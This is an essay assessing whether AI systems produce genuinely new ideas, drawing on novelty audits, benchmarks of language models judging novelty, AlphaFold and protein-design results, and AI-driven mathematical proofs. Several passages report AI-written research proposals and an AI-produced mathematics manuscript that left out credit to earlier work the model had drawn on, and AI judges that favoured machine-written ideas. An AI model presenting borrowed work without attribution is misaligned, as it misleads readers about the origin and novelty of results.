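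An audit can show that an idea is old, but it cannot prove that an idea is new, because the expert may have looked in the wrong place. This audit also had no human proposals for comparison. Researchers often reinvent methods or borrow them without credit, and nobody knows how many human proposals would have passed the same audit. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's score by two points or more.

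Using the scale also means taking a position on premise 3. In Weitzman's model of growth, the basic act of invention is joining two earlier ideas, yet a proposal that joins ideas from two earlier papers could get a 4, which Gupta and Pruthi count as plagiarism. They have good reason to, because the proposals did not credit their sources. But adding two citations would make such a proposal honest without making its method any newer.

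The measures give different results for echo counting. In its wording, 74% of five-word runs are unique, as are all longer ones. Its meaning is probably far from that of the closest passage, unless the comparison includes the right literature. In the audit, an expert who remembers capture-recapture would give it a 5, the score for a direct copy. On Schopf and Färber's scale, where higher scores mean more novelty, it might get a 3, the middle grade, which includes known approaches in new settings. The measures assess different things, and only the audit bears on whether the method is historically new.

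### Citations

Economists and sociologists of science often judge a work's novelty by what later researchers do with it. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017, depends on how many later papers cite a given paper but none of its sources (a), how many cite both (b), and how many cite only the sources (c). The index is (a − b)/(a + b + c), which runs from −1 to 1. If a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20, the index is 40/100, or 0.4. Li, Lin and Wu took a high score as a sign that a paper had replaced the work it built on.

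The index can't be used to judge a new idea, because citations take years to accumulate. It also depends on an honest list of sources. If the paper in the example had cited nothing, b and c would be zero and a would be 80, so the index would rise to its maximum of 1. The AI proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined didn't credit the papers they copied. If researchers published such work, the missing citations would make it look more disruptive. Uzzi's measure, which is based on unusual pairs of journals in a reference list, can score a paper immediately but also depends on an honest list.

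### Language models as judges of novelty

Careful judgement by experts is slow and expensive, so developers of systems that generate research ideas often use a language model as the judge instead. They use its ratings to report how novel the ideas are and, within the system, to discard the weak ones. Both the reported novelty and the selection of ideas therefore depend on how well the model judges.

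Schopf and Färber built a benchmark called RINoBench to test how well AI models judge the novelty of research ideas. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and includes only papers whose reviewers closely agreed about novelty. They converted the reviewers' scores to five grades, from "not novel" to "highly innovative". Seven models, including GPT-5, graded 277 of the ideas after reading a summary of each idea and abstracts of related papers.

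None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest grade. One model's failure on so few ideas would mean little, but all seven failed. They gave mostly grades 3 and 4. Schopf and Färber scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of ideas a model put in a grade that belonged there) and recall (the share of that grade's ideas the model found). GPT-5 had the highest average F1 across the five grades, at 17.2 out of 100. Picking grades at random would score about 18.5.

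The best models' grades were off by 0.93 on average, which is worse than the 0.86 a program would get by answering "3" every time. Schopf and Färber find the models' average error of about one grade somewhat reassuring, but it is no sign of skill. The models saw only short summaries, while the reviewers had read whole papers, which could explain some of the errors. Yet GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known, so it could list the old parts of an idea and still not conclude that the idea was old.

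Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, studied how much the instructions given to a judge matter. From the 2026 ICLR submissions, they selected highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer disputed and poorly rated ones whose originality no reviewer praised. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas in one attempt, without access to literature, and assumed these were less novel than the highly rated papers. Six models judged which of two ideas was more novel. Each answered six times per pair, three times in each order, and the majority answer counted.

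One version of the instructions told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. Another version left out that sentence and only asked which idea was novel. Removing the sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that matched a human idea with a generated one. Its accuracy fell by 52.6 points to below half, with ties counted as wrong. When the two verdicts on a pair differ, they can't both be right, so the instability is real even if some of the labels are mistaken.

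This may be because the sentence changes the question. A model asked to predict what reviewers will like may look for a specific, workable contribution, while one asked to name the novel idea may choose whichever sounds more unusual. Generated ideas often sound unusual. Consistent with this, when Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against trivial novelty, every judge did worse on pairs with generated ideas, but this made little difference on pairs of human ideas.

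To check the labels, a computer science professor compared 30 of the mixed pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and found none of the generated ideas novel. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had got 25 of these pairs wrong. These results are more informative about the judges than about AI's originality, because the human ideas came from some of the best papers at the conference and the generated ones were single attempts by an older model.

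Giving the judges more time to reason made little difference. Systems designed specifically to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary instructions and cost up to 32 times as much. The six judges are no longer the strongest models available, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, even with unlimited web searches.

Showing the judge related papers sometimes made its judgments worse. In one case, a judge rated an idea joining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. When shown separate papers on each concept, it rejected the same idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. This rejection is an instance of premise 3, which the judge accepted or rejected depending on which five abstracts it was given. In another case, the judge first correctly described an idea as a broad combination of known parts, then called it novel because none of the papers it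 was shown combined those parts.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had the judges compare pairs of idea-generating models, as developers often do. Changing only the instructions reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points. Claims that a new system produces more novel ideas therefore deserve little weight if a language model was the only judge. AI judges can also favour machines over people. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they rated research questions written by models above questions from real papers, while experts preferred the real ones because they were broader in scope and less obvious.

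AI judges rate novelty better in fiction than in research. Saakyan and colleagues found that an AI judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than counts of unusual wording did. This makes sense because a reader can tell from the page whether a phrase is fresh, whereas the novelty of a research idea depends on papers the judge may not have.

Since experts disagree, a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) avoids this problem by testing measures against conditions that any sensible measure should meet. One such test, described by Sternlicht and colleagues, adds a paper to the collection of earlier work and checks that the paper's novelty score falls. Likewise, echo counting should lose most of its score once the collection includes a paper on capture-recapture. No existing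 measure did well on every test, though nearly every test had some measure that passed it. The benchmark also showed that people's novelty ratings rise and fall with a paper's general quality, so a system that learns from such ratings could learn to produce ideas that only look new.

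## Protein folding and protein design

It is easier to tell whether a protein is new than whether a research idea is. Databases hold billions of protein sequences for comparison, and an experiment can show what shape a protein has or what it binds to. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is the most frequently cited counterexample to the claim that AI only rearranges what is known, although Gans counts it as interpolation.

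The dispute tends to mix up three claims: that AI gave a new answer to a known question, that it designed a new protein, and that it explained why proteins fold. Clearly, AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, gave new answers, and design programs have produced new proteins. There is much less evidence that any model has explained folding.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. A typical chain has several hundred of them and folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that finding one shape by experiment costs $100,000 or more, and the work can take years. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap to read, so biologists spent 50 years looking for a way to compute the shape from it.

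Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, describe two obstacles to predicting how a protein folds. A chain of 100 amino acids can take more than 10^100 shapes, far too many to try one by one, and no scoring rule was accurate enough to pick the right shape from the many wrong ones that look almost as plausible.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

*Starting at Go* (2023) recounts how researchers turned to evolutionary evidence after calculating the physical forces on every atom proved too hard. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 90. A mutation that changes one of the charges may destabilize the protein, so the versions that survive often have a matching change at the other position. A biologist who lines up the same protein from thousands of species will see the two positions change together, and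 can infer that they touch even though they are 70 places apart on the chain.

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where they exist, the solved structures of a few relatives. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it on structures added up to April 2018 to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly uses each to revise the other. Geometry limits what the pair table can contain. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The last part of the network turns the pair table into atom positions, and the program feeds the result back through the network to refine it.

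Jumper and colleagues also trained the network on its own predictions. They had a first version predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from them. The first network had used all the related sequences, but the new one was trained to reproduce its predictions from fragments of the proteins and fewer related sequences, so it learned to predict shapes from weaker evidence. This improved accuracy considerably.

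### Accuracy away from solved proteins

In the CASP contest, held every two years, research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains whose structures were published after the training data ended. The training set contained no relative of these chains with more than 40% of the same amino acids. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. This is higher than the CASP figure, probably in part because that figure covers single domains (compact sections of a protein), while this one covers whole chains and so includes errors in how the domains pack together.

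Forty per cent is a loose limit, though. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, shares only about a quarter of its amino acids with the chains of haemoglobin, yet they have nearly the same fold. So the test excluded close relatives but probably not familiar shapes. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 is also accurate on new folds, and it correctly arranged the domains of a 2,180-amino-acid chain with no structural relative. New folds are rare in any case. The main databases sort known structures into fewer than two thousand folds.

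The number of related sequences matters more. Accuracy falls substantially below about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. Liu, Neupane and Cheng (2025) built a system on AlphaFold 2 and 3 that was among the best at the most recent CASP, but in *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering* they still describe proteins with few or poorly aligned relatives as difficult.

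In Gans's drug example, a prediction becomes less certain as it moves away from the tested doses. AlphaFold 2 can be accurate far from any solved structure if it has enough related sequences, which are evidence about the protein but not solved structures themselves. One can still call this interpolation in the loose sense, because the network learned how sequences relate to shapes from some evolved proteins and applied it to others. But it answered a question that biologists had been unable to answer for half a century, so we learn very little about the value of its answers by calling it interpolation.

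AlphaFold is automation too, since laboratories already knew how to find a protein's shape. By 2022 its public database held more than 200 million predicted structures, many of them poor in places. Finding that many by experiment, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion, and nobody would have paid for even a hundredth of those experiments. Laboratories still solve structures at about the same rate as before AlphaFold, according to Hill and Stein. AlphaFold therefore did more than make existing work cheaper. But its predictions are discoveries about molecules that already exist, so they aren't evidence that a model can invent anything.

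### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins have more than one shape. Lymphotactin, a human protein that attracts immune cells, switches between two very different folds. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one structure for each sequence, by running five versions of its network and keeping the most confident prediction. Researchers can get it to predict other structures, for example by removing some of the related sequences it takes as input.

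*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a study of proteins that can take two folds, by Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and their co-workers. They generated hundreds of thousands of predictions and concluded that AlphaFold finds the second fold largely through memorisation. It found the second fold for 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. Seven is a small sample, but AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to be higher for the wrong predictions than for those that matched the second fold.

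AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, is a generative model. Like most image generators, it uses diffusion, but it starts from randomly placed atoms instead of static and removes the noise until it has a structure. The same input can therefore give different structures. Besides proteins, it handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. It predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules bound to it, which biologists call co-folding.

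### Placing drugs in proteins

Co-folding models score very well on the standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in 80.5% of cases on the PoseBusters benchmark, and in 93.2% when given the location of the binding pocket. However, the benchmark closely resembles the training data, which a perfectly trained diffusion model would copy.

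Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes published after the training data of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models ended, and measured how closely each resembled its nearest counterpart in that data. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by how closely their bound molecules overlap inside it. If a complex shares 80% of its pocket with an older one and the molecules overlap by 50%, it scores 40 out of 100.

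All four models did worse as the complexes became less similar to the training data. Of the PoseBusters complexes, 87% scored above 50 for similarity, which explains much of the models' success on that benchmark. Škrinjar and colleagues also tested a conventional docking program, which searches for the position with the best physical fit. Given the correct protein shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder.

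They also tried copying, placing each molecule where its counterpart sat in the most similar training complex. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the molecule's position. But the comparison favors copying, because they used the true answer to choose the most similar training complex, and nobody with a new drug would have that answer.

Masters and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions follow physics by altering the protein. In one test they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removed the positive charges that hold the negatively charged ATP in place, but all four models still placed ATP in the pocket. Replacing the same amino acids with phenylalanine, which is bulky, should have pushed the ATP out completely, but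 two of the models still placed it entirely inside, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

They repeated the experiment with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Its confident predictions put the molecule in the right place 78% of the time when the pocket was intact and between 42% and 52% of the time after the researchers had disrupted the pocket. This is damaging, but a little less so than it looks. The archive contains almost no molecules that failed to bind, so training on it doesn't teach a model that a molecule might not bind. AlphaFold 3 also responded to some changes, gradually moving a sugar out of the pocket as Masters and colleagues added chemical groups that prevented it from binding well.

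The difference from AlphaFold 2 is probably due to the data. Protein sequences record the results of billions of evolutionary experiments, but there is no comparable record for drugs. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the molecule was of a common natural type that appears in many known structures, such as a relative of ATP. But adding more data of the same kind may not be enough. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures than its predecessor and was no better on unfamiliar complexes.

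Physics-based methods are still useful. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* (2026), AlphaFold 3 placed fatty molecules on unseen proteins more accurately than conventional docking did. But when the results also had to be physically possible, most of the AI methods scored below AutoDock Vina, a docking program from 2010. The two approaches also work together. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes searches for new binding molecules in which docking programs did about as well with protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2 as with shapes from experiments.

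These studies measure distance from the training data, which is usually missing from the claim that models only interpolate. By that measure, premise 1 fits co-folding models quite well and AlphaFold 2 much less well.

### Designing proteins that nature has not made

Making a new protein is easy, but finding one that does something is difficult. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, so a random one is almost certain to be new, but it is almost as certain to be useless. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made trillions of random proteins and estimated that about one in 100 billion could bind ATP.

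Protein design reverses the folding problem by starting with a shape and looking for a sequence that folds into it. Designers did this well before generative AI. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and their co-workers made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Their program adjusted the shape and sequence in turn to lower an estimated energy. When they solved the protein's structure, it matched the design to within 1.2 ångströms.

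Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington later built RFdiffusion, the best-known diffusion model for protein design, by adapting a network that predicts structures. The developers scrambled the backbones of known proteins with random noise and trained the network to restore them. To design a protein that binds a chosen target, the program starts with randomly placed pieces of backbone next to the target and removes the noise until they form a chain that fits against it. A second network proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then predicts the shape of each sequence, and the designers discard those that don't match the intended backbone. The remaining designs still need a laboratory test to show whether they work.

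In the paper that introduced RFdiffusion in 2023, 19% of the designs the researchers tested bound their targets, roughly 100 times the rate of the laboratory's previous method on the same targets. The gain came almost entirely from choosing better among possible proteins, an improvement Agrawal and his co-authors expected AI to bring to research generally.

How far such proteins are from natural ones depends on whether one compares sequences or shapes. EvolutionaryScale's model ESM3 produced a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its amino acids with the closest known one. Its sequence is new, but it presumably has the same barrel-like fold as its relatives. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* (2025), OpenAI used a small model trained on proteins to redesign SOX2, a protein that helps turn adult cells back into stem cells. More than 30% of the variants switched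 on stem cell markers better than the original, although they differed from it by an average of more than 100 of its 317 amino acids.

RFdiffusion, by contrast, can produce whole arrangements that barely resemble any structure in its training data. The pieces are familiar, mostly the spirals and flat strands found in nearly all natural proteins. This is recombination, consistent with premise 2, but the results are still inventions by any ordinary standard. A defender of premise 3 would have to deny that these arrangements are genuine innovation, which would also exclude Top7 and most of what human protein designers have done.

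### Designs from a general-purpose model

RFdiffusion was built for proteins, but on 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose language models doing the same kind of design by reasoning and writing code. In an example from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the model was designing a small protein to bind to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. It first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to search for shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

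In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins that would bind five human targets. The laboratory company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists the successes by target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
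| TrkA | 1 |

凤凰网 compares GPT-6.2's 10.9% success rate with RFdiffusion's 19%, but the two studies share only three targets, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA. GPT-6.2 had nine successes on those three. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, GPT-6.2's success rate on them was about 5%, so the gap between the two models may be wider than the overall rates show. The comparison is also rough because laboratories can set different thresholds for what counts as binding.

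The 10.9% is not due to GPT-6.2 alone either, because specialised programs chose the amino acids for its shapes and picked which candidates to make. A fairer way to measure its contribution would be to put shapes from other sources, such as known proteins or RFdiffusion, through the same steps and count how many bind.

A low success rate can still be good enough because binding is easy to test. At 10.9%, a laboratory that tries 50 designs is almost certain to find at least one that binds. For TrkA, where the rate was probably nearer one in 64, the chance with 50 designs is only a little better than even. A protein that binds would still have to pass clinical trials to become a medicine, and OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind or whether they are toxic.

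The model did much better when it started closer to an existing protein. Onava also tested antibody fragments whose sequences GPT-6 models had rewritten while keeping their function the same. In one group, 128 of 182 (70%) still bound their targets, and in another, 179 of 272 (66%) did. This fits the weak form of premise 1, that a model becomes less reliable farther from known examples. But the model still succeeded about one time in nine on new shapes, where a random sequence would have had practically no chance.

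GPT-6 models were much worse at predicting an existing protein's shape. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 when given only the sequence, and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. A model can design proteins whose shapes it could not have predicted because a designer can choose a simple, regular shape, while a predictor has to work with whatever shape evolution produced.

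Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 got 93% on PoseBusters, compared with 50% for a specialised docking model. But the structures in that benchmark are public, and OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have raised the model's results. The laboratory tests are better evidence, because nobody could have published their results in advance.

### Why proteins fold

The basic explanation of folding is older than these programs. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and found that it regained its shape and function by itself once they removed the chemicals. The sequence must therefore be enough to determine the shape, with ordinary physical forces folding the chain. Biologists still want to know how a chain finds its shape so quickly among so many possibilities, and exactly how the forces add up to favour one fold over another.

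AlphaFold 2 doesn't answer either question. It learned from finished structures, which don't record how the chain folded. Jumper and colleagues did extract 192 intermediate structures from successive stages of the network's computation, and these change smoothly towards the final answer. The sequence shows how the program revises its estimate. It resembles a protein folding, but there is no reason to think a real chain goes through the same steps.

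The network may have learned some of the physics. It places hydrogen bonds correctly, although Jumper and colleagues gave it no rule for scoring them, and Škrinjar and colleagues say it has learned an approximate version of the energies that decide which shapes are stable. But Masters and colleagues cite research that found it hasn't learned the physics of folding. If it estimated the energies well, its confidence scores should have rated both folds highly for the proteins with two shapes, but they didn't. Even a perfect estimate would be spread across tens of millions of parameters, and someone would have to turn it into a theory that people could understand.

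A biologist who needs the shape of one protein doesn't need that theory, so AlphaFold's predictions are no less valuable without it. The lack of a theory matters more to a chemist designing a drug unlike any in the archive, because a model has few similar complexes to learn from and would need to represent the forces accurately to predict that the molecule won't fit.

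## Discovery in mathematics

A laboratory has to make a designed protein to find out whether it binds its target. A program can often test a mathematical idea within seconds, and the test doesn't depend on anything the model learned. A model that is wrong nearly every time can therefore produce something new and correct, if a program discards the failures.

Suppose that improving a known design takes ten particular changes, and that a model proposes any given one of them once in 20 attempts. It will propose all ten together about once in 10 trillion attempts. But if a program scores every attempt and gives the best one back to the model to build on, each change takes about 20 attempts and all ten take about 200. This method works only if each change raises the score by itself. It would have been little use for improving on Newton's theory of gravity before 1915, because that theory had almost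 no error left to remove.

### FunSearch and cap sets

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, applied this method to cap sets. In a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, three points form a line if their values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In four dimensions this is the card game Set, where the largest collection without a winning trio has 20 of the 81 cards.

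In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and about 10^1975 possible collections of them. One cap set that is easy to find consists of the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. With only two values available, three points can't all differ in any coordinate, so three points on a line would have to agree in every coordinate, which would make them the same point. Mathematicians had found cap sets of up to 496 points.

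The FunSearch engineers wrote a short program that goes through all 6,561 points in some order and adds each one unless it completes a line. A language model wrote only the function that sets the order. In each round, the software prompted the model to improve on some of the best functions so far, ran the result and recorded the size of the cap set it produced. After about a million attempts, one function produced a cap set of 512 points.

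No human had published a cap set that large, so the model can't have copied it. Its training data presumably helped it write sensible code, and the scores guided the search towards larger sets. But FunSearch found a better example of a known kind of object, which is all that Gangloff thinks such systems can do.

The researchers learned from the output because it was a program they could read. In a related search, they noticed that one function treated certain groups of coordinates interchangeably, a symmetry they had not asked for. They then searched only for objects with that symmetry and raised the lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows in the long run, from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2202. The best known upper bound is about 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved.

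### From better examples to proofs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, used stronger models and let them rewrite whole programs. It found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. Google also used it to schedule work in its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of their computing capacity. The gain and the idea behind it are both modest, but under premise 4 the gain would have to count as either automation or not lasting.

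FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score that rises gradually. A proof is either right or wrong, so a nearly correct proof scores zero. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model picks the right step 30% of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 30 billion attempts. If training raises the chance of a right step to 80%, the model will succeed about once in 87 attempts.

Training by reward achieves this by starting with easier problems. For AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, engineers used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The network tried to prove or disprove each statement, and every proof that Lean accepted became a training example. These examples were new, since no person had written them. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad,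 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It solved them partly by training on many variations of the contest problems during the competition.

The training data are therefore no longer a fixed collection of human text. They can grow to include any new proof the checker accepts, which makes the strong form of premise 1 hard to maintain for mathematics. Whether the new proofs contain new ideas is a separate question, and the results of 2026 bear on it more directly.

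### From Erdős to the October release

In May 2026 AI disproved the Erdős conjecture mentioned earlier. Mullainathan saw only small new abstractions in the solution. Disproving a conjecture usually takes a counterexample, so the result fits Gangloff's account fairly well.

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a more controlled test by First Proof, an independent project that evaluates AI systems on unpublished mathematics. For the project's second batch, mathematicians in a range of fields contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted them, using models publicly available on 28 May, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and clarity. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing cost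 tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The models can't have found these solutions in their training data. But seven is the combined total for four systems, so any single one may have solved fewer. The referees weren't looking for new concepts. Since the contributors had already solved every problem, the solutions were at most new to the model, which Boden called psychological creativity.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, many of them on famous open problems. Most came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looks for new ideas in the results. Xie counted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, chose 38 groups on prominent problems and had an AI system read each one, identify the main devices in the proof and search for earlier versions of them. A device counted as "new" if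 the search found no precedent, even if its parts were classical, and as a "new combination" if its parts were established and only their combination seemed new.

By these labels, nine of the 38 were plain combinations and one was a small refinement. The other 28 had at least one element that was new or nearly new. One example concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough by building a network of 1,581 points that needs five. The October proof shows that five are not enough either, but the only network it uses has seven points and dates from 1961. Most of the proof shows that if any such colouring exists, however irregular, then a well-behaved one exists too. Xie's survey classed this step as new.

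Other proofs are clearer cases of recombination. One applies a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a question about infinite groups. Another uses a 2009 theorem about electronic circuits to study whether neighbouring whole numbers tend to have an even or odd number of prime factors.

The labels are weak evidence, because language models are poor judges of novelty and the literature searches were incomplete. The survey also found manuscripts that left out closely related earlier work. For one paper on charged particles, the summary of the model's reasoning cited an earlier work six times, but the finished manuscript never mentioned it. Gupta and Pruthi found the same fault in AI research proposals.

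None of the 38 groups contained a new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced around 2011 and which let mathematicians move problems from one number system to another where they are easier. The new elements are devices built for a single proof, but they are more than better examples, as the survey's account of matrix multiplication shows. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-step scheme repeatedly to ever larger matrices takes about n^2.79 operations for n × n matrices. A system that could only search for constructions would not have produced the October proof, which shows that about n^2.25 operations are possible but gives no usable method for any particular size.

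### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Among the October results, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the best test of premises 2 and 3, because experts have worked through it and had firm expectations about what it would require. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that mathematicians had long thought a proof would need new concepts, but this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at Georgia Tech, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

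The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. Some of the function's zeros are easy to locate. The rest lie in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how accurately a simple formula counts the primes. If none has a real part above σ, the formula's error for the primes up to x is at most about x^σ, ignoring smaller factors.

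There are about 9 × 10^45 primes below 10^48. The Riemann hypothesis would limit the error in this estimate to around 10^24. Before October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros of the zeta function arbitrarily close to the right-hand edge of the critical strip. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that there is a fixed gap between the zeros and that edge. OpenAI's 199-page main proof puts the boundary for the zeros at a real part of 7/8, which limits the error to around 10^42. A human-edited companion paper puts the boundary at 11/12. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

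The proof uses a related sum. Each whole number contributes 0 if the square of a prime divides it. Otherwise it contributes +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So 6 contributes +1, 30 contributes −1 and 12 contributes 0. If these values largely cancel when added, an argument that goes back to the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood shows that a region contains no zeros. Mathematicians have known this for a century but could never prove enough cancellation.

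Xie explains how OpenAI's proof limits the size of the sum. The proof places the sum in a large family of sums, in a number system that includes √−3. Each member of the family multiplies the values by a different repeating pattern of complex numbers, known as a sextic twist because it depends on which numbers are sixth powers. Some of these patterns barely change the values, so the family contains many near copies of the original sum. A limit on the family's average size therefore limits the original too. For example, if 1,000 sums have an average square of 100, their squares add up to 100,000, so if ten of them are copies of the same sum, that sum can be no larger than 100.

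The next step is to rewrite the family using a formula from Fourier analysis, which produces Gauss sums, or sums of complex numbers spaced around a circle. An identity eliminates the +1s and −1s, leaving only cubic Gauss sums. Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson showed in the 1960s and 1970s that these are the coefficients of a highly symmetric function. Its symmetry turns the sextic twist into a quadratic one, which uses only +1, −1 and 0. An existing inequality for quadratic twists is strong enough to finish the argument, while the general one for sextic twists is not.

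Every ingredient of the proof was already in the literature, some for almost 50 years. The survey found no earlier use of the cubic function's symmetry to bound this kind of sum, and labelled the proof a combination that leans towards new. Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed some of the tools for a different problem about cubic Gauss sums. "Seeing our tools used in OpenAI's proof was unexpected," Dunn says in Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. If the people who developed the tools didn't see this use for them, the connection was not obvious from the published work.

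The case supports premise 2. If theorems and techniques count as the pieces, OpenAI's model recombined what people had made. But the case is strong evidence against premise 3. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta that it was "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far, by quite a margin". A defender can deny that it was genuine innovation, but would then have to say the same of many of the best human proofs, which join known techniques in the same way.

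Wolf, Zahavy and Gangloff all argue from the kind of idea a breakthrough seems to need. Number theorists with decades of experience of this problem judged that only new concepts would solve it, and they were wrong. So the belief that some other famous problem lies beyond recombination now deserves less confidence.

A better defence of premise 3 is that people made the pieces. Without Kubota and Patterson's function there would have been nothing to combine, and no model has yet produced a theory of that kind for others to use. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that combining pieces is a lesser activity than making them, or that the existing pieces are nearly used up.

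### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge published no paper, but he released the proof as Lean code, which anyone with enough computing power could check.

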